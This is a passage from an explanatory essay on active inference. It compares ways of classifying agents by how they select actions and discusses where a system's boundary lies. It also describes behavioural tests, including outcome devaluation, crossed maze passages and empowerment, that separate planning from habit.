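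In the heated room, after a "cold" reading, G is 1.11 for waiting and 0.33 for heating, so a system following the sentient rule heats about 69 per cent of the time. The intentional rule adds the term H. Suppose the intended state is a warm room and any cold next state carries a penalty of 4.6 nats. There is a two-thirds chance that the room is cold and will stay cold if the system waits, so H is about 3.1 for waiting and zero for heating. Under the intentional rule, the system then heats about 98 per cent of the time.

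Friston and colleagues suggest that thermostats are merely reactive, that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be intentional. They offer these as illustrations and do not test them. They also write that a baby could not, by definition, act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. Since babies are mammals, the labels apply to particular models, not to whole groups of animals. The paper does apply the scale to cultured neurons, using simulations of the game Pong.

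The lower boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. The paper describes it as a "bright line" between models that include the consequences of action and models that do not. But its examples of reactive behaviour include both model-free learners, which look up the value of each action, and KL control, which selects actions by comparing anticipated states with preferred ones. KL control minimises the risk part of expected free energy in a setting where the agent is certain of its current state. Because it uses predicted consequences, it is hard to see why it counts as reactive under the paper's verbal definition. Thermostats are also hard to classify. The 2022 paper on particles, which has the same lead author, attributes "a weak sort of sentient behaviour" to a thermostat with one degree of freedom, while the 2023 paper attributes none. Much of this disagreement is about the word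 "sentient", which covered any inference behind a blanket in 2022 but required planning in 2023.

### The maze and the Tower of Hanoi

Two simulations show what an intended state adds. In the first, an agent explores a maze of 100 locations. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put, and it senses only whether its current square is white or black. It dislikes black squares. At the start it knows nothing about the layout and can learn something from every unvisited square, so it covers the whole maze in 256 steps and doesn't revisit a square until it has seen all the others.

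The researchers then gave the agent a target location. With a mild preference for white squares, a log odds ratio of one, it took a short cut across a black square. With a log odds ratio of four, which makes white about 55 times as probable as black in the agent's expectations, it took a route of about 20 steps that stayed on white squares. Its backward search reached 32 steps. Learned dislikes can therefore constrain the pursuit of a goal. But the agent had an intended state in both cases, so the maze does not show how well it would have managed without one.

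The second simulation does make that comparison, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four coloured balls stacked on three towers. The balls can be arranged in 360 ways (24 orders of the balls, times 15 ways to divide them among the towers). Two agents had already learned how the balls move, and both faced the same 100 problems, with 12 moves allowed per problem. Both looked only one move ahead when calculating expected free energy.

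| | Sentient agent | Intentional agent |
|---|---|---|
| How it represents the target | As preferred observations | As an intended state |
| Problems of up to four moves | Solved | Solved |
| Problems of five moves or more | Failed | Solved |

The sentient agent could get as far as it did because arrangements that look like the target are less surprising than others, so it could make progress by choosing moves that reduced surprise. Longer problems often require moving away from the target temporarily, and an agent that looks only one move ahead has no reason to do that. The intentional agent could search up to 64 moves back from the target within milliseconds, and it solved all 100 problems.

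This is good evidence that backward search makes a shallow planner much more effective, but weaker evidence for a new kind of behaviour. A sentient agent that looked eight moves ahead could presumably have solved many of the longer problems too, though more slowly, but the researchers did not report testing one. Route-finding software also works out shortest paths from a complete map, so it would belong in the upper class if that were enough for intentional behaviour. The method also assumes exact knowledge of which moves are possible and a precisely stated goal, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge.

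### Where the lines fall

| Scale | Proposed by | What it measures | Where its main line falls | Kind or degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere, adaptive | Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2018 | Whether a system selects actions by expected free energy | Between systems that do so and all others | Kind |
| Minimal, hierarchical, counterfactual | Corcoran and colleagues, 2020 | How a model represents time and alternatives | Between tracking slow rhythms and evaluating alternatives | Kind at the line, degree above it |
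| Ordinary, strange particles | Friston and colleagues, 2022 | Which states influence which, and how much they fluctuate | Where actions stop directly influencing internal states | Kind for the influences, degree for fluctuations and time horizon |
| Reactive, sentient, intentional | Friston and colleagues, 2023 | What enters the rule that selects actions | At predicted consequences, and again at an intended state | Kind, though planning depth varies by degree |

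Three of these scales have a boundary in nearly the same place, because adaptive systems, counterfactual creatures and sentient agents all select actions by predicting the consequences of each. Two classes are enough if the only question is whether a system does this, and they leave fewer boundaries to argue about. Corcoran and colleagues' middle category is worth adding for any system that anticipates regular changes, because anticipation is easily mistaken for comparing actions. A heater that has learned when the room gets cold, and comes on at six each morning, predicts the cold but not what would happen if it stayed off. The intentional category is useful when the question is whether a system can reach distant goals.

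The particle typology suits simulations, where modellers have the equations of motion and the agreed division into sensory, active and internal states that it requires. Hardly anyone has these for a commercial product or an animal. Even when both are available, classifying a system as "strange" leaves its time horizon to be determined separately.

### Three meanings of degree

People also describe some systems as more self-evidencing than others. On Hohwy's view, all self-organising systems self-evidence, so the difference can only be in how much they do it or how they do it. A system might be called more self-evidencing because it gathers more evidence for its model, because its model is deeper, or because the evidence has more to do with its own survival.

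The amount of evidence is the easiest to calculate and the least informative about planning. Any system with a Markov blanket can have a score, and simple ones often do well. Suppose that one controller has a fixed model that gives each "warm" reading a probability of 0.99. Another starts with no idea how common "warm" readings are, treats every rate from zero to one as equally likely, and learns as it goes. Their total surprisal for ten readings, in nats, depends on the room:

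| Ten readings | Fixed model | Learning model |
|---|---|---|
| All "warm" | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Five "warm", five "cold" | 23.1 | 7.9 |

Low surprisal means high evidence, so in a steady room the cruder, fixed controller scores clearly higher than the learning model, which gave probability to rates that never occurred. If the fixed controller also runs a powerful heater, its own actions keep the room steady and its score high. Similarly, Corcoran and colleagues argue that very simple and very complex organisms can be equally good models of the same environment if they keep their sensory states equally predictable. Comparisons between systems with different senses are even less informative. A device with two possible readings will usually have lower surprisal than an animal that can see, simply because there is less to predict.

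Depth includes how far ahead a model predicts, how many time scales it covers, and how many alternatives it considers. The fixed controller has none of these. The hierarchical creature has several time scales but no alternatives, and the intentional agent in the Tower of Hanoi looked one move forward and 64 moves back. Anyone who calls one system deeper than another therefore has to specify which kind of depth they mean.

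The third meaning concerns whether a system's survival depends on the evidence. For living things, *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* ties self-evidencing to observations compatible with survival. Kiverstein and colleagues similarly say that a system engaged in adaptive active inference maintains itself under precarious conditions, through parts that keep one another viable. A room controller usually scores low on this meaning. If the room goes cold for a month, the controller's readings will be very surprising under its model, but the controller will remain intact.

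The three measures come apart in the systems already described:

| System | Evidence for its model | Depth of its model | Bearing on its own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with a fixed expectation, in a steady room | High | None | Little |
| Minimal creature, in plentiful food | High | None | Direct, since it starves without nutrient |
| Intentional agent in the Tower of Hanoi | High once it has learned the puzzle | Considerable | None, since failing the puzzle leaves it intact |

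Averaging each row would be a mistake, because neither foresight nor having something to lose makes up for lacking the other. The puzzle-solving agent has foresight but nothing to lose, and the minimal creature is the reverse.

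## Deciding where the system ends and what it maintains

A route planner that lists three journey times compares alternatives but cannot act on the comparison. Suppose its user is a driver who always takes the road at the top of the list without predicting anything. Neither alone counts as adaptive. Together they predict the result of each option and act on the predictions, so the pair counts as adaptive if treated as one system, provided the planner ranks roads by expected free energy. Two people could agree on every fact about the planner and the driver and still reach opposite verdicts because they drew the system's boundary differently. Anyone giving a verdict therefore has to say first what the system is, and over what period.

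### Several boundaries around one thing

A cell has a Markov blanket, and the organ it belongs to and the animal that contains the organ may each have one too. Kirchhoff and colleagues described organisms as blankets within blankets in 2018. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, concludes that this statistical property does not pick out a unique or fixed boundary. Theorists stress different boundaries depending on what they want to explain.

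Hohwy places the edge of the mind where the sense receptors deliver their input and where motor commands leave, mainly in the spinal cord. In reply, Clark describes a 2010 experiment in which Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that they read emotional sentences more slowly. A later study found that enhancing feedback from facial muscles sped up reading. If the normal process runs from brain to face and back, a boundary at the receptors cuts through the mechanism. That is a reason to consider a wider boundary, but it doesn't prove that the face is part of the mind, since coffee also changes how fast people read without being part of the mind.

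The period over which a system is described matters as much as where its boundary is drawn. A caterpillar returns to much the same states each day, but over a summer it becomes a butterfly and never returns to them. Van Es and Kirchhoff therefore treat an organism's steady state as an approximation that holds for a stated duration, such as one 24-hour cycle. An organism's materials can change even faster. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole membrane in about four to ten minutes, so a blanket made of particular molecules would be gone long before the cell was. Anyone drawing the boundary has to decide whether it follows the molecules or the pattern they form.

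### A blanket in the model and a boundary in the world

If the choice of boundary depends on the theorist's interests, blankets may not exist outside the theorist's model. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that the free-energy literature confuses two kinds of blanket, which they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for networks in which arrows run from causes to effects. In these networks, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg and colleagues regard this Pearl blanket as part of the model, whereas a Friston blanket is meant to be a real boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

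The main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's cortex can make neurons in the patient's spine fire, which moves the leg. If the cortical command is the internal state, its Markov blanket contains the spinal neurons, which the command affects, and the hammer, which also affects those neurons.

The blanket has to include the hammer because knowing whether it struck changes what one can infer about the command. Suppose that a blow and a command each occur one time in ten, independently, and that either is enough to make the neurons fire. If the neurons have fired, the probability of a command is 0.53. Learning that the hammer struck lowers it to 0.10. The calculation is correct, but few people would say that the hammer belongs to the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as internal instead does not help, because the blanket would then include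 anybody who kicks the leg directly.

Adding the tendon that the hammer strikes to the network moves the hammer outside the blanket. But this changes only the level of detail in the diagram, not the patient, and a more detailed diagram would always include some cause closer to the neurons.

Bruineberg and colleagues find the same dependence on choices in Friston's 2013 simulation of a primordial soup, in which a ring of particles appeared to form a membrane. The procedure first labelled the eight most densely coupled particles as internal and then traced their blanket. It counted electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the mechanical forces that were also in the simulation. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders can either keep the original, modest notion of a blanket, which doesn't establish where minds end, or add metaphysical premises, in which case any conclusion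 about where minds end rests on those premises.

The best reply, I think most readers will find, gives up part of the claim.

A Markov blanket cannot reveal where a system ends, but a proposed blanket can still be wrong. Once someone has fixed the variables and the time scale, we can use data to test whether the inside and outside are independent given the blanket. The beam between Huygens's clocks seems to fail that test. In *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, Bogotá adds an earlier step, which is to identify the boundary on other grounds, such as a physical membrane or a set of processes that keep one another going, and only then draw a blanket in the model to represent it. This will disappoint anyone who hoped that mathematics would settle where the mind stops, but it matters little for classifying a system, which requires a boundary that others can check,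 not a unique one.

### Whose existence is at stake

Self-evidencing concerns a system's own continued existence, so the next step is to decide what has to continue. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of smoking. The habit survives only if the person keeps smoking, which may kill them. We can correctly describe the habit as maintaining itself and the person as failing to maintain themselves.

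The most developed account of what it takes to maintain oneself comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind to the self-maintenance of living things. It centers on operational closure. A set of processes is operationally closed if each process enables at least one other in the set and is enabled by at least one other in the set. In a cell, as van Es and Kirchhoff describe it, metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane allows control over what enters and leaves, and that exchange supplies metabolism. For a pebble on a beach, they list flowing water, harder stones, transport and abrasion. Water moves the pebble and the movement abrades it, but the abrasion enables none of the other processes, so the set is not operationally closed.

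The second notion is precariousness. A process is precarious if it would stop without the processes that enable it. On the enactive view, closure and precariousness together make a system autonomous.

Autonomy in this sense does not require a system to respond to danger. Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced adaptivity in 2005 to add that requirement. By the definition that Kiverstein and colleagues quote, an adaptive system can, at least sometimes, adjust its own states and its relation to its environment when it comes close enough to the limits of viability. It must distinguish tendencies that approach the limits from tendencies that recede from them, and act accordingly. It must also turn the first kind into the second, or at least move them closer to it, so that its states do not reach the limits "with an outward velocity".

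An adaptive mechanism responds to a variable's velocity as well as its level. Suppose that two cells each have ten units of stored energy and die at zero, but one is losing two units a minute and the other is gaining one. A mechanism that responds only to the level treats them alike, whereas an adaptive one treats only the first as in danger.

Adaptivity is therefore not the same as adaptive active inference. A system can detect that a reserve is falling by comparing two successive measurements, without predicting what each possible action would bring. Corcoran and colleagues imagined a minimal creature that tumbles when its latest error exceeds the previous one. This creature could meet Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity without comparing any actions.

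### Foresight and self-maintenance come apart

*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, gives an example of the opposite case, foresight without self-maintenance. The example is the control centre for Britain's electricity grid, which monitors millions of sensors to hold the transmission network at 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand and the weather, and can call on reserves such as the water stored above Dinorwig power station in Wales. A version that compared releasing water with changing the price would select actions by their predicted consequences.

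The centre even depends on its own success, since it runs on electricity. After a long enough blackout, its backup generators would fail and it would stop. But its silicon and copper would remain, and it could resume when the power came back. A cell without energy loses the membrane and enzymes it would need to start again. Nave distinguishes systems whose activity depends on their own activity from systems whose existence depends on it.

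| | Selects actions by their predicted results | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls apart unless its own activity rebuilds it** | A person planning a meal | Corcoran and colleagues' minimal creature |
| **Stays intact when its activity stops** | A grid controller that compares forecasts | A clock pendulum |

The rows follow Nave's criterion, "closure of constraints", because operational closure is too broad. Evaporation feeds clouds, clouds feed rain, rain fills the seas, and the seas supply evaporation. Each process enables the next and would stop without the one before it, so the water cycle passes the test for operational closure that the pebble failed. Closure of constraints comes from theoretical biology. Constraints are structures, such as membranes and enzymes, that channel a flow of energy. In an organism, the activity they channel has to rebuild them continually.

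The table also separates who chose a goal from what happens to the system if the goal is wrong. People chose the 400-kilovolt target, and if they reset it to 350, the control centre would maintain the new voltage just as reliably. But a cell might burst if its pumps held the wrong concentration of salt.

### Can a free-energy model capture living autonomy?

Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe the top row of the table in terms of free energy, but several critics think this cannot work. Bogotá reports that Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer hold that an organism preserves its organisation while its structure keeps changing, and that writers on free energy often don't make clear which of the two is supposed to persist.

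Nave takes the objection about possibilities further, arguing that organisms live through, and depend on, changes in what they can do that nobody could list in advance. No fixed set of states or equations therefore defines what they must return to. According to the publisher's summary, Nave's later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), criticises the idea that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) similarly argue that a living system's disorganisation makes possible a reorganisation that nobody could have specified beforehand. MIT Learn's *A Drive to Survive* (2026), a listing for an interview with Nave, extends the criticism to the whole tradition that explains both guided missiles and animals by feedback control.

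Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an exploring agent never settles into one pattern of activity. They base this on metastable dynamics. The parts of a metastable system tend both to act independently and to coordinate, so the system can change pattern without an outside push. They regard obsessive-compulsive disorder as a weakening of this flexibility. Their closest existing model is a simulated bacterium that switches between running and tumbling as its free energy changes.

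This answers the complaint that free-energy systems must settle down, but not the complaint about new possibilities, because the programmers gave the bacterium both of its modes at the start. Versions of the theory that assign probabilities to whole paths through time have the same limitation. Bogotá points out that these need no steady state, but somebody still has to choose the variables that define the paths. A modeller can reasonably reply that a fixed list of variables is good enough for an hour of a bacterium's life. The objection then applies only to longer periods, which is another reason to state the period.

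In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined linear systems with random fluctuations and weak coupling, which are about the simplest to which the principle could apply. They found that placing sensors and actuators between a system's inside and outside does not guarantee a Markov blanket.

Inside and outside can be correlated given the sensor's present reading, even when the sensor is their only connection. Suppose the outside pushes a sensor, which pushes the inside, with no influence running back. Each of the three variables relaxes towards zero at a rate of 1 and receives equal, independent noise. If each push has a strength of 1, the correlation between inside and outside given the present reading is about −0.04. With a strength of 3, it is about −0.36. The correlation remains because the inside is still responding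 to earlier readings, which cannot be fully inferred from the present one. If neighbouring variables instead push each other equally, and weakly enough for the chain to remain stable, the correlation given the present reading is exactly zero.

That is the symmetry Aguilera and colleagues have in mind, and they consider it highly unusual in living things. They add that the principle describes a system's average behaviour given the blanket, which leaves out the system's history. They compare this to evolution, where a population's actions might maximise fitness on average, but that average is little help in predicting what one animal with its particular past will do next.

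Kiverstein and colleagues take the symmetry result seriously because enactive agency requires an asymmetry, in which the organism adjusts its own coupling to the world. They reply that the independence condition can fail temporarily while holding in the long run, and that a useful model may idealise. But the condition might fail just when the organism is adjusting its coupling, which is what the model was supposed to explain. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts most of the derivations and agrees that the usual state-based formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He proposed a path-based formulation as a remedy, but this was a conjecture. In any case, the one-way chain is asymmetric and contains no agent, so the symmetry result limits where the mathematics applies but does not distinguish living systems from non-living ones.

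Van Es and Kirchhoff try to define autonomy directly in terms of Markov blankets. They give every process in a cell its own blanket, with a larger one around the whole network of processes. One process enables another when its active states largely determine the other's sensory states. As long as the network runs, each process receives its expected input.

They acknowledge that a shingle beach is also a blanketed collection of blanketed pebbles, and that strong coupling does not distinguish processes that support each other from processes that disrupt each other. They also acknowledge that, in their model, if one process stops, the surprise should spread until the whole network collapses, although a real organism often has a second way of doing the same job. They claim only to have captured a limited version of autonomy. A model of this kind can represent self-maintenance that biologists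 have already found, but finding it takes physical evidence of what decays, what repairs it and where the energy comes from.

### Five things to settle before testing

The grid control centre and a single cell show what the answers look like.

| Question | Grid control centre | Single cell |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the boundary? | Around the control room, its computers and its sensors | Around the processes that build and supply one another, including the membrane |
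| Over what time scale? | A day of balancing supply and demand | From one division to the next |
| Which variable does it maintain? | The grid's voltage | Its own working chemistry |
| Who or what set the target? | The people who run the grid | The cell's organisation, as natural selection shaped it |
| What happens to the system if it fails? | It stops, but can restart when power returns | It breaks down and cannot restart |

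## Testing whether actions depend on their predicted consequences

After fixing a system's boundary, time scale and target, an assessor still has to find out whether the system compares the predicted results of its possible actions. Good behaviour in one setting is not enough to show this, because the mathematics of active inference can describe even a coin sorter. The assessor has to change something that would affect only a system that predicts consequences, then check whether the behaviour changes.

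### Cheese, shock and a cue

The standard setting is a T-shaped maze like the one van Oostrum and colleagues worked through, with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other and a cue in a third location. A coin toss decides which arm holds the cheese, and the cue shows "left" or "right" accordingly. Entering an arm is final, and the agent keeps receiving whatever it finds there.

Suppose the agent's preferred distribution gives cheese a probability of 0.59, each of the two cue signals 0.20 and shock 0.01. The hidden state is which side the cheese is on, and the agent initially thinks both sides equally likely. It looks one move ahead. Entering an arm gives cheese or shock with equal probability, so the expected surprisal under the preferred distribution is −½ ln 0.59 − ½ ln 0.01 = 2.57 nats. Visiting the cue gives one of two signals, each with a surprisal of −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats. Either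 move reveals where the cheese is, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

| Move | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter either arm at the start | 2.57 | 0.69 | 1.87 |
| Visit the cue at the start | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| After the cue, enter the arm with the cheese | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| After the cue, enter the arm with the shock | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

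The agent therefore checks the cue and then goes to the cheese. (The figures are rounded after subtraction.)

The visit to the cue is weak evidence of anything, even though it looks like curiosity. All the opening moves have the same information gain, so information gain doesn't affect the choice. The agent chooses the cue because it prefers a signal to an even chance of a shock. Even if the cue were broken and showed random signals, it would score 1.61, still better than the arms.

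Published simulations confirm that cue visits are a poor guide to whether a system compares predicted outcomes. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) reports 200 trials of a similar maze with a planner that puts no value on information. The planner visited the cue in 79 per cent of trials and reached the reward in 82 per cent. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) tests two other planning methods that put no value on information. Neither visited the cue in 200 episodes, and both found the reward about half the time. All three methods compare predicted outcomes, but only the first visited the cue.

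### Changing what the agent wants

A better test is to change the agent's preferences after it has learned the maze. The experimenter swaps two numbers, so that shock has a preferred probability of 0.59 and cheese 0.01, and allows no retraining. The opening move should stay the same, since an even chance of cheese or shock still has an expected surprise of 2.57. The move after the cue should change. If the signal is "left", the expected surprise is now 4.61 for the left arm and 0.53 for the right, so a planner turns right at the first opportunity. A system that has stored the rule "go where the signal points" keeps turning left until enough bad outcomes have altered the rule.

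Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, the researchers let them drink either that flavour or a different one for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour that the lever produced.

The lever delivers no food during such a test, because a mouse that tasted the unwanted food could learn to press less without having predicted anything. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, a study of rats, used ten minutes of unrewarded choice, so that the rats had to rely on what they already knew about each action's outcome. Afterwards the researchers offered both foods freely to check that the rats had lost interest in one. In the maze, the equivalent precaution is to count only the first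 choice of arm after the swap.

### Changing what an action leads to

The companion test keeps the preferences and changes the consequences. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by the two tests together. In the usual version, called contingency degradation, an animal that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. It then presses less. But a habit could also fade over many unrewarding presses, so the speed of the change matters.

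The maze allows a cleaner version of this test. The experimenter crosses the passages, so that a left turn leads to the right arm and a right turn to the left arm, and lets the agent walk through them while both arms are empty. The agent can learn where each turn leads, but nothing about whether either turn leads to cheese. When the cheese returns and the signal is "left", a planner turns right because that turn now leads to the left arm.

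It is worth making both changes together as well, because an agent might simply switch sides whenever anything unusual happens. For a planner, the two changes cancel out. After a "left" signal, the predictions are:

| Preferences | Passages | Planner | Stored habit | Agent that switches after any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Straight | Left | Left | Left |
| Swapped | Straight | Right | Left | Right |
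| Original | Crossed | Right | Left | Right |
| Swapped | Crossed | Left | Left | Right |

### Habit that looks like planning

A table of stored answers would pass in all four rows if it had one entry for each of the eight combinations of signal, preferences and passages. If training covered all eight combinations, the system's choices would look exactly like a planner's.

Testing the system on new cases, drawn from a set too large for it to store, can rule out a lookup table. With ten crossing points in a row, each straight or crossed, there are 1,024 layouts, and a lookup table needs 4,096 entries. A planner needs to know only what one crossing does. If a system trained on 100 layouts turns the right way in the other 924, it isn't looking up answers. It may have learned to count crossings, which would still mean it has learned something about where its turns lead. The test would then leave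 open whether it compares two turns or works out only one.

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with a widely used gambling task. The player first chooses A or B. Each choice leads to its own second-stage state 70 per cent of the time and to the other choice's state 30 per cent of the time. Each state then offers a chance to win money, with odds that drift. Suppose somebody picks A, lands in the state that A rarely reaches, and wins. Someone who repeats winning choices out of habit will tend to pick A again, while someone who plans will tend to pick B, because B leads to that state more often. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning brought no gain in accuracy on this task, so researchers have to detect planning from the pattern of choices rather than the winnings.

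Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that strategies without any model can also produce the pattern expected from planning under certain conditions. A player might follow the rule "if B's usual state has been rewarding lately, choose B", which gives the same choice as planning but involves no prediction. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally reverses which choice usually leads to which state, so no fixed rule of this kind stays right for long.

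### Planning that looks like habit

Mistakes in the other direction often begin with a failed devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues found that people with three days' training kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day's training pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports a close replication, in which experimenters refilled bowls of Fritos or M&Ms until volunteers wanted no more. These volunteers responded to the devaluation however long they had trained. Two later replications also found no effect of training, but many people in them kept pressing despite the devaluation, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits within a day.

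Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The evaluation of devaluation* that those people may instead have still wanted the food, to eat later, or pressed because they were bored. The team repeated the experiment with money, turning one of the two rewards into a loss, and analysed the choices of 107 students. Habit-like pressing became much rarer, and extra training again made no difference. Students who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to keep pressing. The team's reanalysis of the two earlier data sets also linked apparent habits to weak devaluation.

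An average fall in people's liking for a food is therefore not enough, because those who kept pressing may be the ones whose liking never fell. With a machine, the assessor has to confirm that the new preferences have reached the part that chooses.

A wrong model can also make a planner look inflexible. Suppose the maze agent believes that the cue's signals are random. After a "left" signal, it still thinks the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, so both turns score 2.57 before and after the swap. The swap therefore won't change the agent's choices, even though the agent compares predicted outcomes every time. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) make the general claim in *Active Inference* that when an active inference agent behaves irrationally, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions, never in its decision mechanism. This is true by construction of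 agents built to use active inference, but it doesn't help with an unknown system, because any failure could be explained as planning with a bad model.

The planning method can also be at fault. Nuijten and colleagues also used a maze in which moves can go wrong and a safe option guarantees a third of the full reward. Agents using standard planning by expected free energy visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes, although they had always visited it in the simpler maze. This method undervalues the cue because it scores fixed sequences of moves and cannot account for the agent seeing the cue before choosing its next move. Agents using either of two methods that do account for this visited the cue every time.

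Success in unfamiliar cases is much stronger evidence that a system's actions depend on their predicted consequences than failure is evidence that they don't. A planner can fail for many reasons, but a system that makes no predictions has few ways to keep succeeding in new cases.

### Looking for the predictions themselves

An assessor who can inspect the system's internals can test this more directly by looking for a predicted outcome for each available action, including those the system rejects.

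A prediction of an action's consequences is hard to identify inside a system. Anything that registers a "left" signal carries the information that the cheese is on the left, so a researcher who decoded the internal states of a pure habit system would find "cheese on the left" there too. Crossing the passages helps, because it changes the result of a left turn but not the signal. Similarly, the reversals in the gambling task make an action's destination vary independently of its chance of reward, so researchers can separate neural activity that predicts a state from activity that predicts a reward. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States* attributes predictions of states to one region of the frontal cortex.

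A system may make a genuine prediction and still choose without using it. To test for this, the assessor has to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes. In the maze agent, the assessor changes the predicted result of a left turn from cheese to shock and leaves the signal, the preferences and the passages alone. If the agent now turns right, its choice depended on the prediction. This takes one line of code in a small simulation, but the same intervention in an animal or a large neural network may disturb much else, so a changed choice is weaker evidence there.

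### Empowerment

Wilson and colleagues grade agency with a number instead. Their measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it observes next:

empowerment = max I(A; O′)

Here I is mutual information, A is the action, O′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action. In a maze this simple, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions with distinguishable results.

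| Where the agent is | Actions with distinguishable results | Empowerment | Grade of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Two, because left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| In an arm | One, because nothing it does changes what it finds | 0 bits | Low |
| At the cue | Three | 1.585 bits | High |

Their agent also looks one move ahead and goes to the cue first. Unlike the calculation above, their model treats both arms as leading to a single hidden state, from which cheese or shock follows at random. Entering an arm then teaches the agent nothing about hidden states, and only the cue has an information gain, of one bit (0.69 nats). With the preferences used above, an arm would score 2.57 instead of 1.87. If the agent sampled its moves by score, it would go to the cue first 72 per cent of the time instead of 57. The maze is the same, so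 these differences come only from the modeller's choice of hidden states.

Empowerment measures how much control is available, and an agent can have control without planning how to use it. An agent that knew what each move would bring but chose at random would still have 1.585 bits at the cue. Swapping an agent's preferences for cheese and shock can distinguish planning from habit, but it would not change this figure in either case. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this potential empowerment from actual empowerment, which counts only the options that the agent's preferences leave open. They note that an agent that loves cheese would always have zero actual empowerment, because it always makes the same choice. Its potential empowerment at the cue would still be the maximum.

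The figure also depends on how the modeller divides up observations. In a popular software version of the maze, each observation combines a position, a reward and a context, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possibilities. Each action leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment starts at its maximum and the grades disappear. Wilson and colleagues report this and suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about.

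They hope the grades will guide governance, which would mean constraining agents with low empowerment externally and influencing the preferences of those with high empowerment. But their agent drops from the highest grade to the lowest when it walks from the cue into an arm, even though it selects actions the same way in both places.

### Is expected free energy the right score?

Devaluing an outcome or changing an action's consequences shows whether a system's choices depend on predicted outcomes, but not whether the system scores those outcomes by expected free energy, as the strict definition of adaptive active inference requires. Several researchers doubt that the free energy principle implies this particular score.

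According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), minimising expected free energy is optimal under both Bayesian decision theory, which concerns getting good outcomes, and optimal experimental design, which concerns learning as much as possible. Another argument for it is based on consistency. An agent that minimises free energy should expect to keep doing so, and should therefore select policies that minimise free energy in the future.

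Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that expected free energy is not the free energy of the future. They take the ordinary formula for variational free energy, apply it to a future observation and average over what the agent predicts. The result differs from the usual score by one term:

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

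In the maze, with exact beliefs, the free energy of the future equals the expected cost, 2.57 for an arm and 1.61 for the cue. The 0.69 credit for learning appears only if someone subtracts it. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is present "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy. They add that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal, as a free energy should be, whereas expected free energy normally lies below expected surprisal. That gap grows with how much the agent learns from the action.

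They also claim that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because the formula can be written with a penalty for information gain. That claim seems too strong for this maze, where a better fit to the observation exactly offsets the penalty and leaves the agent indifferent to information.

The main criticism has gained some acceptance in the field. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) cites it and accepts that the usual description of the score is "not entirely correct". *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) lists four formulations from the literature and poses the problem of deriving them all from a single definition.

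In a derivation that first appeared in 2025, Kenny traces the problem to two approximations behind the usual formula. The first assumes that the coming observation will leave the agent's belief about hidden states unchanged. The second replaces the model's joint distribution of states and observations with the agent's own posterior multiplied by the distribution of preferred observations. Together they make states and observations independent, which reduces the information gain to zero, even though people value the formula for that term. In the maze, the agent would then learn nothing about where the cheese was by seeing it.

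Kenny uses neither and scores a policy by the divergence between the states it is likely to produce and the preferred states. If the states are cheese, shock and the two signals, the divergence is 1.87 for an arm and 0.92 for the cue, so the agent behaves as before. The replacement that Millidge and colleagues propose, a divergence between predicted and desired futures, gives the same two figures. Their divergence would also stay the same with Wilson and colleagues' hidden states, whereas expected free energy changes.

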